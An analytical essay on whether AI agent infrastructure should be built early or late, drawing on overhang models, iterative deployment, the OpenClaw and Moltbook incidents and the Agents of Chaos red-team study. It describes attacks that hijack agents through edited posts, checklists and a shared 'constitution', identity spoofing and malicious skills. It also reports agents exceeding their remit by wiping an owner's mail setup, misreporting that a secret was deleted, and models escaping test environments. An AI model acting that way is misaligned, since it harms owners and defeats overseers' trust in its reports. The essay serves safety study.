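Whether a fast restart is more dangerous than steady progress depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, though Gan takes both figures from a scenario rather than from measurements. In the model, some of the danger builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, and the rest comes with each advance to a new level, however quickly the advance happens.

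Gan then considers a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. Compute doubles every six months throughout, so the developer passes through each later level faster after the pause. If the pause comes at the very start, when models are still fairly safe, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage removes 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because the model in use during the pause is already dangerous.

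In this calculation, the overhang makes an early pause safer. The result reverses if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, for instance because nobody has time to notice a problem in one model before the next arrives. People who worry about overhangs usually believe something like this, and Gan's model shows that their argument depends on the assumption, though not whether it is true.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that racing ahead would not keep progress gradual. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might soon discover how to run a thousand better AIs on the same hardware. Training an AI also takes far more hardware than running one copy, so the chips freed when training ends can run many copies. The page adds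 that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build much more computing hardware. That is a good reason to doubt his commitment to the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

A long pause may also become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. After two years of growth in compute, it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less time to detect the work and respond. In the paper's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months.

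Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. As more companies and countries acquired the means to advance very fast, each would have more reason to fear that another might secretly go first. If the deal then collapsed, the race would be faster than if there had been no deal. Forethought accepts that this drawback is small for someone who expects disaster without a deal.

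In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists an overhang of compute or algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire, and notes that the world would also lose the chance to adapt to weaker AI. He prefers a short pause just before full deployment. His models often favour moving quickly to a system that is ready to use and then waiting months or a few years. During that pause, researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in safety work, and they find the most in the first months of testing.

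Much of the urgency in Bostrom's models comes from counting only the interests of people alive now, many of whom could die while waiting for medicine that superintelligence might provide. In his simplest comparison, success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, which would justify up to a 97 percent risk of extinction. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and they could support much longer delays. Life expectancy also depends little on whether an agent can book flights this year or next. The case for testing a finished system before release applies to infrastructure better than the case for hurrying does, although a pause at that stage deliberately stores up capability. The safety of such a pause depends on what people do during it and how they end it.

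### Christiano's dry tinder

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose organisation housed the evaluation team that became METR, applied the idea of an overhang to agents. He was defending the publication of evaluations and other information about what agents could do, even if it encouraged investment in them. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models. He argued that if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, they would leave "dry tinder", neglected potential that small investments could later turn into large gains.

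When researchers improve agents now, they use up easy improvements that a better-funded industry would otherwise make later, so later progress slows. Christiano guessed that bringing powerful AI one day closer now would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day later is worth about twice as much as an extra day now, because safety researchers will have more powerful systems to study and governments will take the risks more seriously.

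The net effect of one day's acceleration is −1 + r × v, where r is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day relative to a day now. Christiano's central guesses are r = 0.5 and v = 2, which give −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. The table shows both ends of his range and adds a column for v = 4, since he thought the true value could be much higher than two.

| Days given back later | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
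|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Whether the net effect is good or bad therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Christiano acknowledged this uncertainty, calling himself ambivalent about speeding up agents. He leaned slightly towards thinking it helpful but strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a safety strategy.

The value of r also varies from field to field. Christiano noted that it must average zero over all AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. It is high only where investment has been low and can grow easily, so the argument stops applying as a neglected field attracts money. He thought r was well below zero for computer chips, where extra investment now makes further progress easier.

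He also favoured agents because people could follow their work. Agents of the time, such as AutoGPT, broke a goal into steps, each written in ordinary language that a person could read. If such agents improved, developers could reach a given level of ability with smaller models, whose hidden reasoning would be less of a worry.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that agents would stay like this. He pointed out that AutoGPT did not work, and he expected developers to get better results by training whole agents on complicated tasks and rewarding success. Such agents would do more of their planning internally, where nobody could read it. If he was right, faster progress on agents would bring systems that are hard to inspect, and Christiano's second reason would count against acceleration. Christiano replied that he expected written reasoning and tool use to matter more and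 more, and offered to bet on it.

Both were partly right. Claude Code and Codex, the leading coding agents, break large projects into smaller tasks for a model, much as Christiano expected. But developers have also trained models such as DeepSeek's R1 by rewarding correct final answers, which is closer to Habryka's prediction. Developers have already used most of the stored-up potential for a sudden advance. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as possibly the most important technology of the moment and a large source of revenue. Speeding up agents today would therefore recover much less time later than it might have in 2023.

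### The same gap, the opposite advice

*The Agency Overhang*, also from 2023, starts from nearly the same observation, that GPT-4 could do many short intellectual tasks better than most people but could hardly carry out a long plan. It calls this gap an agency overhang and warns that better training or better software around the model could close it within weeks or months. The software was especially worrying because its makers designed it to work with any model. A developer could test a model alone, find it harmless, and then see someone else turn it into a capable agent.

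Christiano's argument gives some reason to close the gap early, while models are weak. But *The Agency Overhang* says that rushing to build agents would only make people less safe, because models as capable as GPT-4 already existed. It recommends stopping the training of more powerful models, to keep the gap from widening, and studying agents built on weaker models such as GPT-3. Researchers would move slowly to stronger models only after they understood how those agents form goals.

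The two sides give different advice, but both would rather have capable agents built on modest models than clumsy agents built on very powerful ones. Christiano wrote that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the priority would be to slow progress beyond GPT-4 and get useful work from the relatively safe models of the day. The two sides disagree about whether work on agents can produce capable agents on modest models while training continues at full speed. Since 2023, both agents and the underlying models have advanced rapidly.

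### What builds up when infrastructure waits

None of these arguments transfers directly to agent infrastructure. During a pause in training, factories keep making chips for other customers, and those chips are available when the pause ends. Delaying infrastructure builds up no similar stock. A bank that waits three years to give agents accounts still has to build the account systems after the wait.

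The work that remains when a delay in infrastructure ends makes a sudden advance less likely. Someone still has to write the software, connect it to shops and banks, and settle who pays for mistakes, and some of that work has to happen in order. Delay also reduces the use of agents, and so the revenue that pays for new chips, which could slightly slow progress in the models themselves. A pause in training, by contrast, leaves chips free for other paying customers.

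During a delay, models become more capable while no one gains practice in letting them use the withheld systems. A developer can still learn from training and private tests, but a bank's fraud team learns little from agents it never sees. AI Impacts similarly distinguishes stopping training from stopping deployment. It says safety researchers can study an unreleased model if its developer shares it, while society largely needs widespread use in order to adapt. Alarming demonstrations can supply part of the experience that comes from use, but iterative deployment, in which developers release successive systems and learn from their use, depends on the rest.

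Delay also builds up demand. If an agent could save a company a million dollars a year but cannot get access to its suppliers' systems, the company will press for access, and the pressure will grow as agents improve. When suppliers give in, they may build in months what they would otherwise have built over years. By Christiano's arithmetic, if companies later make up half of the lost time, postponing a payment route by a year delays its spread by only six months. Those six months could still be valuable, but companies would have built the route with less time to test it.

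The early World Wide Web shows how quickly pent-up demand can take effect once the other requirements are met. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that the Web went very quickly from an obscure technical standard to a household name because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines, and wanted the services it could offer. Supporters of waiting can also use this example, since existing infrastructure made the sudden spread possible. Today's ordinary websites could likewise allow agents to spread suddenly, even if nobody builds special connections for them.

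### Four combinations of timing and progress

The effect of delaying infrastructure therefore depends on how much models improve in the meantime. The table compares early and late infrastructure under continued and slower model progress.

| | Model progress continues | Model progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure comes early | People gain practice with each generation of agents, but stronger successors inherit access | People have the most time to learn and repair failures, but a fast restart would meet access already in place |
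| Infrastructure comes late | Capability and demand build up, and the first agents admitted are already strong | Capability builds up more slowly, but people gain little practice and chips may still accumulate |

If infrastructure comes early and models keep improving, little unused capability builds up, and the danger is instead an infrastructure overhang. The outcome then depends on whether people can tighten permissions and improve safeguards as fast as new models arrive. If a bank takes a year to correct a flaw, the agents using its systems by then will be much more capable than the ones that revealed it.

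If the bank builds its infrastructure late while agents keep improving, it avoids small failures now but may face larger ones later. Its first agent customers could be able to work unattended for weeks, and its staff would have no experience with even weaker agents. The argument that delay stores up a sudden advance applies most strongly in this case. But the bank can still avoid a sudden change by opening access gradually once its safeguards are ready. And if the safeguards improve during the delay, strong agents may do less harm in a well-protected system than weak agents would have done in a poorly protected one.

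Slowing model progress while building infrastructure early gives people the longest time to study the same agents in real use, but it also combines both kinds of overhang. If developers accumulate chips during the slowdown and then resume at full speed, much stronger models could arrive within months and immediately use existing accounts and payment routes. A government that wanted this combination would have to plan the end of the slowdown as carefully as its beginning, perhaps by gradually raising a limit on training.

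If both are slow, fewer things can go wrong in the short run. *The Agency Overhang* recommends roughly this, with laboratory studies of weak agents in place of wide use. But if nobody carries out those studies, models will be stronger when the delay ends and people will know little more than they did at the start.

A bank or software company that decides to wait cannot choose among all four options. It controls its own accounts and connections, but the speed of model progress depends on a few developers and on governments. Unless they slow that progress, the firm can choose only between admitting agents now and admitting much more capable ones later.

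## How early deployment uncovers failures

Admitting weak agents early helps only if people learn from the agents' failures. Someone has to notice a failure and report it to a person who can fix the fault, and then everyone exposed to the fault has to install the fix. For example, if an agent sends a customer's refund to the wrong card, the shop's payment company learns nothing until the complaint reaches an engineer who has the agent's records. Other shops stay at risk until they run the corrected software.

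Supporters of building early tend to stress the start of this chain, and wide use does produce failures. But events in 2026 suggest that the later steps break down more often.

### How much use it takes to see a failure

Suppose an agent has probability p of failing in a particular way on each task, independently of its other tasks. The chance of seeing that failure at least once in N tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the failure occurs in one task in 10,000, a team that runs 1,000 tests before release will probably miss it, because the chance of seeing it is only about 10 percent. If 30,000 customers then give the agent one task each, the chance that at least one of them encounters the failure is about 95 percent.

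| How often the agent fails | Tasks for a 50% chance of seeing it | Tasks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 70 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 700 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 700,000 | about 3 million |

Someone also has to notice the failure. If a task fails with probability p and people notice a fraction q of failures, the chance that they notice at least one in N tasks is 1 − (1 − pq)^N. For a failure that occurs about once in 10,000 tasks, 30,000 tasks give a 95 percent chance if people notice every failure, but 26 percent if they notice one in ten. They would then need about 300,000 tasks to reach 95 percent.

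On average, it takes 1/q failures for someone to notice one, or ten in this example. The failure rate p does not affect that number, so a rare fault takes longer to find than a common one but does no more damage before it is found. This is the best quantitative argument for early deployment, since ten wrong bookings do far less harm than ten emptied bank accounts. After discovery, however, the damage does depend on p. A service with this fault that handles a million tasks a day will fail 100 times a day until the repair reaches everyone.

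Automated monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

The formula also overstates how much real use reveals, because real tasks resemble one another. Thirty thousand flight bookings reveal little about how an agent handles refunds. An attacker can also look for the conditions that cause a one-in-10,000 accident instead of waiting for it to happen.

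### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has made learning from use an explicit policy. In 2023 it said that it would release successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each one. It argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low, and would avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without such experience was very difficult. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it did not name a measure for detecting such a shift.

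OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, tied early deployment to a view of how AI develops. OpenAI said it had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a single jump. People could only practise for that moment, by treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI's example was GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

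Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, was closely involved in planning that release and objected to this account, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He said that OpenAI had practiced iterative deployment by releasing GPT-2 in increments and sharing lessons at each step, and that none of its caution came from expecting a jump. The timeline supports him on the increments. OpenAI demonstrated the model to a few news outlets, later published a partial version, and released the full model some months after that.

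Brundage's larger worry was that if the company remembers GPT-2 as a case of needless caution, it will keep releasing systems unless those who want to hold one back have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Iterative deployment doesn't require such a rule. The 2025 statement says that OpenAI may limit riskier systems to trusted users or constrained settings, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that even a gradual rollout can expose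 the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has dealt with it.

OpenAI can observe how people use a model on its own servers and can withdraw it, but nobody can do either for an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is an agent that connects a language model to its owner's files, accounts and messaging services. It launched in November 2025 and quickly became popular, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. By default, it runs every half hour to work through a checklist. Owners extend it with skills, many from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

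In January 2026, 404 Media described experiments in which the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that attackers could get into an agent left open to the internet and read its owner's private messages. He also planted a skill in the marketplace to show how an attack could spread through it. Late that month, researchers at DepthFirst found that a malicious website could steal a user's login token and take full control of OpenClaw after a single click. OpenClaw's developers patched the flaw shortly before the first public report on 3 February.

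Moltbook, a discussion forum meant only for AI agents, went viral in late January. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Researchers from the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. The database service's keys are meant to be public, and separate rules control which records each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not turned those rules on.

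Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that this fault exposed login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained working credentials for other services in plain text. An attacker could have used the tokens to take over any agent's account on the site. Anyone could also edit any post. O'Reilly found the same fault independently, and 404 Media reported it.

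The repair was quick but took several attempts. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the fault at 22:06. Moltbook closed the tables that held tokens and owners' details at 23:29, then the private messages at 00:13. Wiz kept checking after each fix and discovered that visitors could still change posts, which Moltbook stopped at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a future product. Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, a little over three hours after Wiz's first message.

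The ability to edit posts was more dangerous than it would be on a forum for people. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that an owner joined the site by adding an instruction to the agent's checklist to fetch new posts and respond. The agent could also edit that checklist. A malicious post might therefore get the agent to add an attacker's instruction, which would look like the owner's each time the agent read the list. Wiz reported no such attack, though it said that everything posted while the database was open was in doubt.

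The number of agents that took part is uncertain. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million within 72 hours, an academic quoted in Fortune (2026) on 3 February said 770,000, and a later study put registrations in the first weeks at 2.6 million. All three figures count accounts, and the site did not limit registrations. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes that a researcher got one agent to register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Moltbook also could not tell whether an AI or a person with a script had written a post. The database's count of roughly 17,000 human owners, or about 88 accounts each, is more reliable.

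One early analysis of Moltbook's first three days collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments, which suggests that most of the site's million and a half agent accounts did very little. For anyone hoping to learn from Moltbook, this matters as much as the leak, because it leaves far less behaviour to study than that many active agents would have produced.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Researchers learned more about agents from a much smaller trial. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated virtual machine, memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their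 own instructions.

This setup was less strict than OpenClaw's own security advice, which is not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. The results therefore show what can go wrong in a badly protected system, as many real ones are.

Ten of the eleven main case studies describe failures. Some took no skill to cause. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each were enough to put a mail server out of action. One agent was asked to keep a stranger's secret and then to delete the email containing it. It had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its owner's local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner discovered that the email was still there only because he checked the mailbox on the provider's website instead of trusting the agent's report.

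Other failures depended on how a person asked. An agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole message. Another agent caught an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, because the account's permanent ID did not match. When the impostor opened a new private channel, the agent had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative control.

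The most elaborate attack used a "constitution", a set of rules for the chat server that a researcher and an agent wrote together. The agent saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added rules instructing the agent to trick other agents into shutting down and to remove certain people from the server. It refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the rules until it complied. The agent also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

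The agents also had successes. One rejected more than 14 variations of disguised commands, including instructions hidden in an image. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails directly. In the only cooperative case among the eleven, one agent worked out how to download research papers and taught the method to another agent whose machine was set up differently.

Some successes were less reliable than they looked. Two agents dismissed an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to dismiss it, but they checked by asking the account that the email said was stolen. In another exchange, one agent warned another that a researcher was probing their files, and the other promised to refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this promise in the second agent's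 memory, so it may not have carried over to later conversations.

None of this gives a value for p, because the researchers looked for examples of failure rather than rates and did not document every unsuccessful attack.

### Which failures needed real use

Early deployment is most useful for finding failures that no test before release would have found. Such tests could have found many of the failures at OpenClaw and Moltbook, so those failures add little to the case for deploying early. The table sorts examples by what would probably have been enough to find them, starting with the easiest to find.

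| Failure | What would probably have found it |
|---|---|
| Moltbook's database open to any visitor | A routine check of access rules |
| Unlimited registration of agents | A script that registers accounts in a loop |
| Theft of OpenClaw login tokens by a website | A security audit |
| Mail server filled by large attachments | A load test |
| Impostor accepted in a new private channel | A test of identity checks across channels, if someone thought of it |
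| Private details disclosed along with a whole email | People trying many different requests |
| Hostile rules passed from one agent to another | Several agents sharing channels with a hostile person |
| Skills that exploit agents for profit | Probably only a live marketplace |

The first four are ordinary security faults. A company could have found them without admitting any customers' agents, and Wiz found the worst of them within minutes. The next three appeared when agents interacted with people or each other, and they are hard to predict by testing a model alone. Several of Shapira's colleagues tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one thought of switching to a different channel.

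Yet a closed study with twenty participants uncovered those three failures. Finding them required real email, real chat and inventive people, but not a public release. A bank could run a similar trial with its own staff and dummy accounts.

Early deployment exposes agents to criminals with something to gain, which a closed trial cannot easily do. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a ClawHub skill that offered financial advice but sent every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without editing the skill. Another skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token cheaply before the agents received any, and could sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for public demand. A research team might imagine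 such schemes but would struggle to guess which ones people would find profitable.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from those that follow from how language models work. A model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as the same stream of tokens, so they regard prompt injection as a structural feature rather than a fixable bug. Deployment can repeatedly reveal such failures without helping anyone fix them.

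### Why reports leave out the cause

The person who notices a failure seldom has the records needed to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into three groups: system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the tools and web pages an agent encounters; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. If a malicious web page gets an agent to send out private data, the page is a contextual factor and weak input filtering is a system factor. The developer can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can block the site.

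Choosing between such repairs requires the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Public incident databases rarely contain these records, because they depend on voluntary reports and public information, and companies regard the records as sensitive. Even a developer with all the records can be unsure what caused a failure. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

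Legal duties to report apply mainly to grave events. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California law also covers one kind of event before harm occurs, when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. Neither the Moltbook leak nor anything in *Agents of Chaos* appears to meet it.

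Aviation and health care collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. This is a serious gap in the case for building early, which depends on learning from the near misses and small losses that weak agents are supposed to produce instead of disasters. If a travel agency's agent nearly books 400 seats instead of four and a clerk cancels the order in time, no law requires the agency to tell anyone, so other agencies may not learn about the problem until it happens to them.

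Flaws in OpenClaw's code had a much better reporting channel, since software developers have long published security advisories. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, and another 150 followed in under two weeks, while developers were still merging the earlier patches. By 15 May the total had reached 602, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) traced the code fix for all but 130. No comparable channel exists for failures in an agent's behavior, such as wiping its owner's mail setup at a stranger's request.

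### What the failures cost and taught

The closed study caused only minor problems, including a mail setup that somebody had to reinstall, some wasted computing time and an alarming false message to the agent's email contacts.

The public episode did more harm, though the total is hard to estimate. SC Media reported that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Many of the malicious skills carried programs that steal passwords and other data from Macs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* describes a SecurityScorecard scan that linked 549 exposed agents to earlier breach activity, although this does not prove that OpenClaw caused the breaches.

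Security specialists learned little new from these failures. Wiz had already found similar faults in other AI-written applications. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune that Moltbook was a live demonstration of everything security researchers had warned about and deserved attention as a warning. O'Reilly had demonstrated the attack through the skill marketplace before the large criminal campaign there became public.

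The public failures did provide a motive to act. OpenClaw began to scan skills only after malware had appeared in its marketplace, even though O'Reilly had already shown how it could get there. Many organisations behave like this, and supporters of early deployment can fairly say that warnings don't protect anyone unless someone acts on them. Still, the theft of strangers' passwords is a serious harm to accept in exchange for a malware scanner.

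On this evidence, early use in closed trials produces much more knowledge relative to the harm it causes than early release to everyone. Closed trials still carry risk. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models had escaped a test environment. But if a trial uses weak agents and dummy accounts, most of what can go wrong stays within the trial.

### Whether later systems applied the lessons

OpenClaw quickly arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every skill on publication and again each day, and it took on O'Reilly as its lead security adviser. When OpenClaw announced the scans, it warned that they would not catch a skill that used ordinary language to talk an agent into doing harm.

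The scanners also missed more familiar attacks. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two that appeared on 17 May told users they had to paste a command into their computer's terminal to make the skill work. More than 300 skills had used the same trick in February, yet ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two new skills. Another skill hid its malware at the start of a file with 22 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and on 1 June it announced further screening with NVIDIA.

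The marketplace was growing faster than anyone could review it. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of skills nearly doubled between March and July. It also tested scanners on a carefully reviewed sample, and the worst caught about 22 percent of the problem skills while the best caught about 61 percent.

Fixes to OpenClaw reached many owners but not all. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that SecurityScorecard had found 12,812 OpenClaw agents open to remote takeover. In August, *ASTELD* (2026) cited counts of more than 500,000 agents facing the internet and more than 15,000 that attackers could exploit directly through known flaws. These counts come from different sources and may not be comparable. If they are roughly right, the vulnerable share had become small by August, but there were at least as many vulnerable agents as in February because many more people were running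 OpenClaw.

A falling share of vulnerable servers can overstate how many owners install repairs. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked five flaws in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, across servers exposed to the internet. Most of the apparent repair came from changes in which servers were online. Repairs to a shared protocol are even harder to install, because its users have to change together.

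There is little evidence that other companies learned from OpenClaw. Irregular recommended running agents in short-lived isolated environments, accepting only skills with a verified author, and making each skill declare what it needs so that the platform can block anything else. The flight booking of November 2026 followed a similar principle, but payment companies were replacing card numbers with tokens long before OpenClaw. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents, with identity, authorization and security among its priorities. OpenClaw and Moltbook had failed in those areas, but the announcement came so soon afterwards that NIST was probably already preparing it.

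## Whether lessons from weak agents hold for strong ones

Even an organisation that finds a fault and repairs it everywhere learns only about the agents it was using at the time. Suppose a bank admits its customers' agents for a year, loses no money, and so might raise their spending limits. That year is good evidence about next year's agents only if they would fail in roughly the same ways as this year's, and customers may have replaced the underlying models several times by then.

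### Failures that weak agents cannot produce

Some failures occur only when an agent is persistent or skilled enough to cause them. Using a weak agent more widely makes its rare failures easier to find, but it won't reveal failures that the agent cannot cause at all.

Persistence alone can make an agent much more likely to get past a barrier. Suppose the barrier around a customer database has a flaw, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it. An agent that gives up when blocked makes one attempt per task, while a more persistent agent makes many. If an agent makes n independent attempts, its chance of getting through is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

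| Attempts per blocked task | Chance of getting through in that task | Blocked tasks for an even chance of seeing it happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | about 7,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 700 |
| 100 | 1% | about 70 |
| 1,000 | about 10% | about 7 |
| 10,000 | about 63% | 1 |

A company that watches the least persistent agent run into the barrier 1,000 times will probably see it hold every time. If the company then switches to an agent that makes 1,000 attempts per blocked task, the same barrier will fail in about one such task in ten. A barrier with no flaw would hold against every agent in the table. Real attempts are not independent, since a skilled agent learns from each one, so its chances of getting through a flawed barrier may rise faster than in the table.

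A clean record therefore has at least two possible explanations. The safeguards may be sound, or the agents may have been too weak to defeat them. Both would produce the same record, so a manager who began by thinking them equally likely should still think so after a million clean tasks. The company can upgrade its agents without much worry if the safeguards are sound, but if the current agents are merely weak, the trouble starts with the upgrade. To find out which is true, somebody has to attack the safeguards deliberately, with more skill than the current agents have.

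A model's record can also look clean because nobody searched in the right place. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find the three break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed, so that model's known record left out the incident for seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

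### Wentworth's argument

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, revise it and try again. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) accepts that this process usually works. Wentworth argues that if it also works for AI alignment, people will probably survive advanced AI, so the fatal cases will mostly be those in which it fails. Wentworth concludes that anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on those cases. Someone could accept this argument about where to direct effort and still believe that trial and error will probably be enough.

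Wentworth's readers were already familiar with two ways the loop could break. Capabilities might jump suddenly, so that the first system after the jump has to be right, or a model might behave well to deceive the people testing it. Most of the essay concerns more ordinary failures, several of which require neither a jump nor a scheming model.

People can hide problems from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail silently, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, has the same effect. It removes some faults, but it can also reinforce the ones raters overlook, even when the model is weak. A payment company could make the same mistake if it judges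 its agent system by the number of disputed charges, because that number also falls when customers can't find the complaint form.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it and finds that it works perfectly, but never asks whether others could turn it into a bomb. Running the generator for longer would not lead them to ask. Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the harm it did to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use. Something similar could happen if shopping agents working for rival stores gradually settled on higher prices without any single sale looking wrong.

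Finally, trial and error requires a way to measure success. Wentworth quotes Christiano's example of a voter, Bob. We can learn by experiment what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would help create the society he wants. This is a smaller problem for payments than for agents that give advice, because a bank can check that the right person received the right sum.

Infrastructure doesn't divide cleanly into cases where the loop works and cases where it fails. The same payment system can give fast feedback about duplicate charges and very slow feedback about price-fixing. Engineers can sometimes speed up slow feedback, for example by planting a fake customer record and checking whether any agent reads it. Wentworth's list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about each safeguard.

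### The case for continuity

Supporters of iterative deployment reply that capability grows gradually, so each system is a fair guide to the next. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI wrote that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden jump saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

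Measurements of time horizons support the premise. Kinniment and colleagues reported a short doubling time, but the growth has been fairly regular. The people who attempted the hardest tasks may have been more skilled than the rest, which could bias the measurements, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this. Individual models have also been close to the trend. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

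But a particular behaviour can change abruptly even when general ability grows steadily. In the table above, persistence grows tenfold with each row, but within two rows the barrier goes from failing in one blocked task in 100 to failing in most of them.

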